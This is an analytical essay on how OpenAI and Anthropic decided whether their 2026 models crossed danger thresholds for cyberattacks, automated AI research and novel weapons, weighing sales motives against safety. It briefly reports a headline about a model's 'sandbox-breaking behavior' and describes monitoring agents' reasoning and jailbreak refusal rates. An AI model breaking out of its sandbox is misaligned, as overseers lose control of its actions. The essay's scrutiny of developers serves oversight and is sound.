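A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

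The August announcement placed burdens on OpenAI before it had a product to sell. The company paused work that didn't meet its new requirements, isolated its testing environments, restricted network access and encrypted the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including in training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring increases the computing needed by about 20%.

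In a post on 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical, mainly because experts had seen it break into a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra had also found and used two unreported flaws while attacking recent browser flaws. OpenAI said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

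OpenAI's August announcement is a stronger sign than its September confirmation that the company was willing to accept an inconvenient result. A company that only wanted to protect its launch could have said nothing on 7 August. OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the threshold only once the label no longer stood in the way of a launch. That timing fits a company that declares danger when it is ready to sell, but the expert assessments also gave OpenAI better evidence in September than it had a month earlier.

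Not all of OpenAI's delays that summer can be attributed to the threshold, because the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

### Selling one model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can sell a dangerous skill to some customers and withhold it from others. Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and refuses many cyber and biology tasks, while Claude Mythos refuses fewer of them and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic earns no more per token from vetted customers, but offering Mythos lets it keep customers who would have no use for a model that refused their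 work.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when someone asks Fable to write an attack, a filter blocks the request and an older, weaker model answers instead. A security firm can apply for access to Mythos. A company outside the vetting programme can buy Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan the company's code and lists the flaws to fix, but doesn't give the company direct control of the model.

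Anthropic also drew the line between allowed and blocked tasks in a commercially convenient place. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, even the public version is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which ordinary programmers want it to do. The filters block turning a flaw into an attack, which fewer programmers need. This line also makes sense for safety, because defenders have to find flaws before they can repair them.

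Safeguards annoy customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) mentions feedback about safeguards alongside feedback about price and data retention. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If that is right, being above a threshold became less of a commercial disadvantage within ten weeks.

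Anthropic advertises the restricted skill too. In one of its tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, about 150 more than Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, which found 81.3%. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for new flaws. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it has to repair the flaws and would notice if they weren't real.

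As in the payoff model, being able to sell the skill weakens the motive to hide a high cyber score.

### Is a warning also an advertisement?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in spring 2026, sceptics accused it of exaggerating, as Epoch AI recounted. Their suspicion is understandable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for the public is also telling customers, investors and governments that the model is very powerful. Restricting access can also make the model more desirable.

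The charge came up again that autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, an Arabic-language news report, says sceptics saw the company's prospectus as part disclosure and part marketing. They thought the talk of a model that could soon help build its own successors might be marketing.

Investors may even reward caution. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the shares rose 8% to $99. The delay may not have caused the rise, but it evidently didn't scare investors away.

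The main reply is that declaring a model dangerous burdens the developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors customers' use of Astra at "significant compute cost". OpenAI later described its September pause in training and testing as "a real competitive cost", but it was arguing that its rivals should accept common standards, so it had a reason to stress the burden. Anthropic moved dozens of staff from building models to security and monitoring.

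A developer could declare that its model has reached a danger threshold for publicity even if the safeguards are expensive, because companies also spend a lot on ordinary advertising. If a reputation for building powerful models brings in more money than the safeguards cost, the developer can pay for real safeguards and still profit. It's more useful to ask whether the danger was real.

Outside testers confirmed much of what developers reported about their models' cyber skills. Irregular found Astra far better than Sol at attacking real software. For Mythos Preview, the closest thing to a check is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the institute's cyber tests. Sceptics can cite this result, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public while OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and released it. But Mythos Preview is no less dangerous because a second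 model has similar skills, even if that makes it less unusual.

The two companies made different decisions about models with similar test results. Anthropic may have been too cautious, or OpenAI may have been too relaxed. They may also have trusted their safeguards to different degrees, or given different weight to skills that the institute's tests didn't cover. Anthropic also didn't need a threshold to restrict its model. Its system cards from September 2026 report cyber tests separately from those under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and there is no cyber threshold in the summaries.

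The critics are probably right that warnings help sell these models, but they have much less support for the claim that the warnings about cyber skills were false.

### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling progress

Anthropic's decisions on automated AI research are much harder to check. In September 2026, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI.

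Both statements can be true, because the 26% figure is compatible with either a modest speedup or a doubling. Suppose a year of research consists of 100 equal pieces of work. If Claude does 26 of them instantly and people do the other 74 at their usual speed, the work takes 74% of a year, so research runs 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also makes people 1.5 times as fast at the other 74, the work takes about 49% of a year, so research runs slightly more than twice as fast.

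Claude could also be leading work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as extra experiments with little chance of success. METR's Thomas Kwa has modelled why a surge in AI-written code needn't speed up research by as much, though he notes some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a project's time goes to coding and the other half to waiting for experiments and thinking about them, instant coding can at most halve the total time.

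Staff can report large productivity gains while their company's models improve only modestly faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the models' benchmark scores were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far too high.

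### What counts as a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the definitions that Anthropic's threshold depends on. A company meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it makes as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two.

How much progress has sped up depends on what counts as a normal year. Under the policy, Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose benchmark scores used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in the best period, and now rise by 22. The current pace is 2.2 times the average but only about 1.8 times the best.

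Anthropic also has to decide how much of the speedup came from AI. The policy requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in pace, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. If research runs at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 60% of the gain, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.6 times the old pace, but 60% would surely count as a substantial part.

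The measurements are too imprecise to decide a close case. METR's speedup estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with a speedup well below the threshold or far above it.

### From ruled out to met in seven weeks

In May, long before Anthropic declared the threshold met, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a lot before it could fully automate it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of Anthropic's evidence wasn't public.

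Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that by August the company had revised both this threshold and the one for novel weapons. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

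METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore accurate but misleading, since most people would take it to mean well below two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is the clearest case of a developer interpreting its results generously near a threshold, and an outsider found it only because Anthropic let METR read the private version.

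METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR didn't accuse Anthropic of hiding an obvious crossing, and Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Opinion at METR later shifted or divided. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' November report and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

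Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, dates from 26 October. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company amended the prospectus on 2 November to say that it might soon meet the threshold, though no current model had exceeded it. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 hadn't met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told the US stock market regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

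The last two statements don't contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other includes a forecast. The policy is right to allow forecasts, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster pace, the research behind them is already over.

At least three things could explain why Anthropic went from "no" on 22 September to "yes" on 10 November. It had finished training another internal model that autumn, so its research may really have sped up. METR had just published an estimate close to two. And investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of a prospectus, which is a much harsher penalty than criticism of a system card.

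Advertising is a weaker explanation, because Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company publicising an achievement would probably have announced it there, although the prospectus could still have advertised it to prospective investors.

Anthropic's declaration also committed it to less than OpenAI's Critical threshold required of OpenAI. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record important development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

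Outsiders can't judge the forecast for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons seem genuine, but they would also apply if the evidence were embarrassing.

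### Novel weapons stay below the line

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached it. A model meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September, Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It then ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

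In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

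The feasibility scores are a good reason to conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold, because a model that saves time on an unworkable plan doesn't replace an expert. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, agrees with the decision. But he says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and he asks how high the number would have had to be to change its answer. He also disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 hadn't met the threshold for AI research.

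Biological capabilities also attract customers. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 correctly predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. If demand alone led developers to declare thresholds, CB-2 would be a good candidate, but Anthropic hasn't declared it.

### Do sales and safeguards explain the decisions?

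The decisions fit the availability of safeguards better than they fit demand. Developers accepted that their models might be dangerous in biology when they had filters to offer, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical when its safeguards were ready for launch. But an honest company would often show the same pattern, because a developer that sees a dangerous skill coming will start work on safeguards, and the two tend to arrive together. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI published its plans for stronger safeguards when its models were approaching the High level in biology.

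The simplest rival explanation is that the models got better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises figures that OpenAI published on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main set of test texts, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company says striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once it fell below 0.8. Customers don't buy a model for its perplexity, so OpenAI would have little commercial reason to skew this score. However, OpenAI chose the texts and drew the connection with the new abilities itself.

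Rising capability explains why developers declared more thresholds reached in 2026 than in early 2025, and why they reached the lower biology thresholds before the higher ones. It can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, or why Anthropic described a factor just short of two as "not yet".

Thirteen prominent decisions by a handful of companies are too few to distinguish statistically between these explanations, especially since companies rarely announce that they considered a threshold and found nothing new. Developers would help by saying before testing which results would count as crossing a threshold. A company that then changed the threshold after seeing the score would have to explain why.
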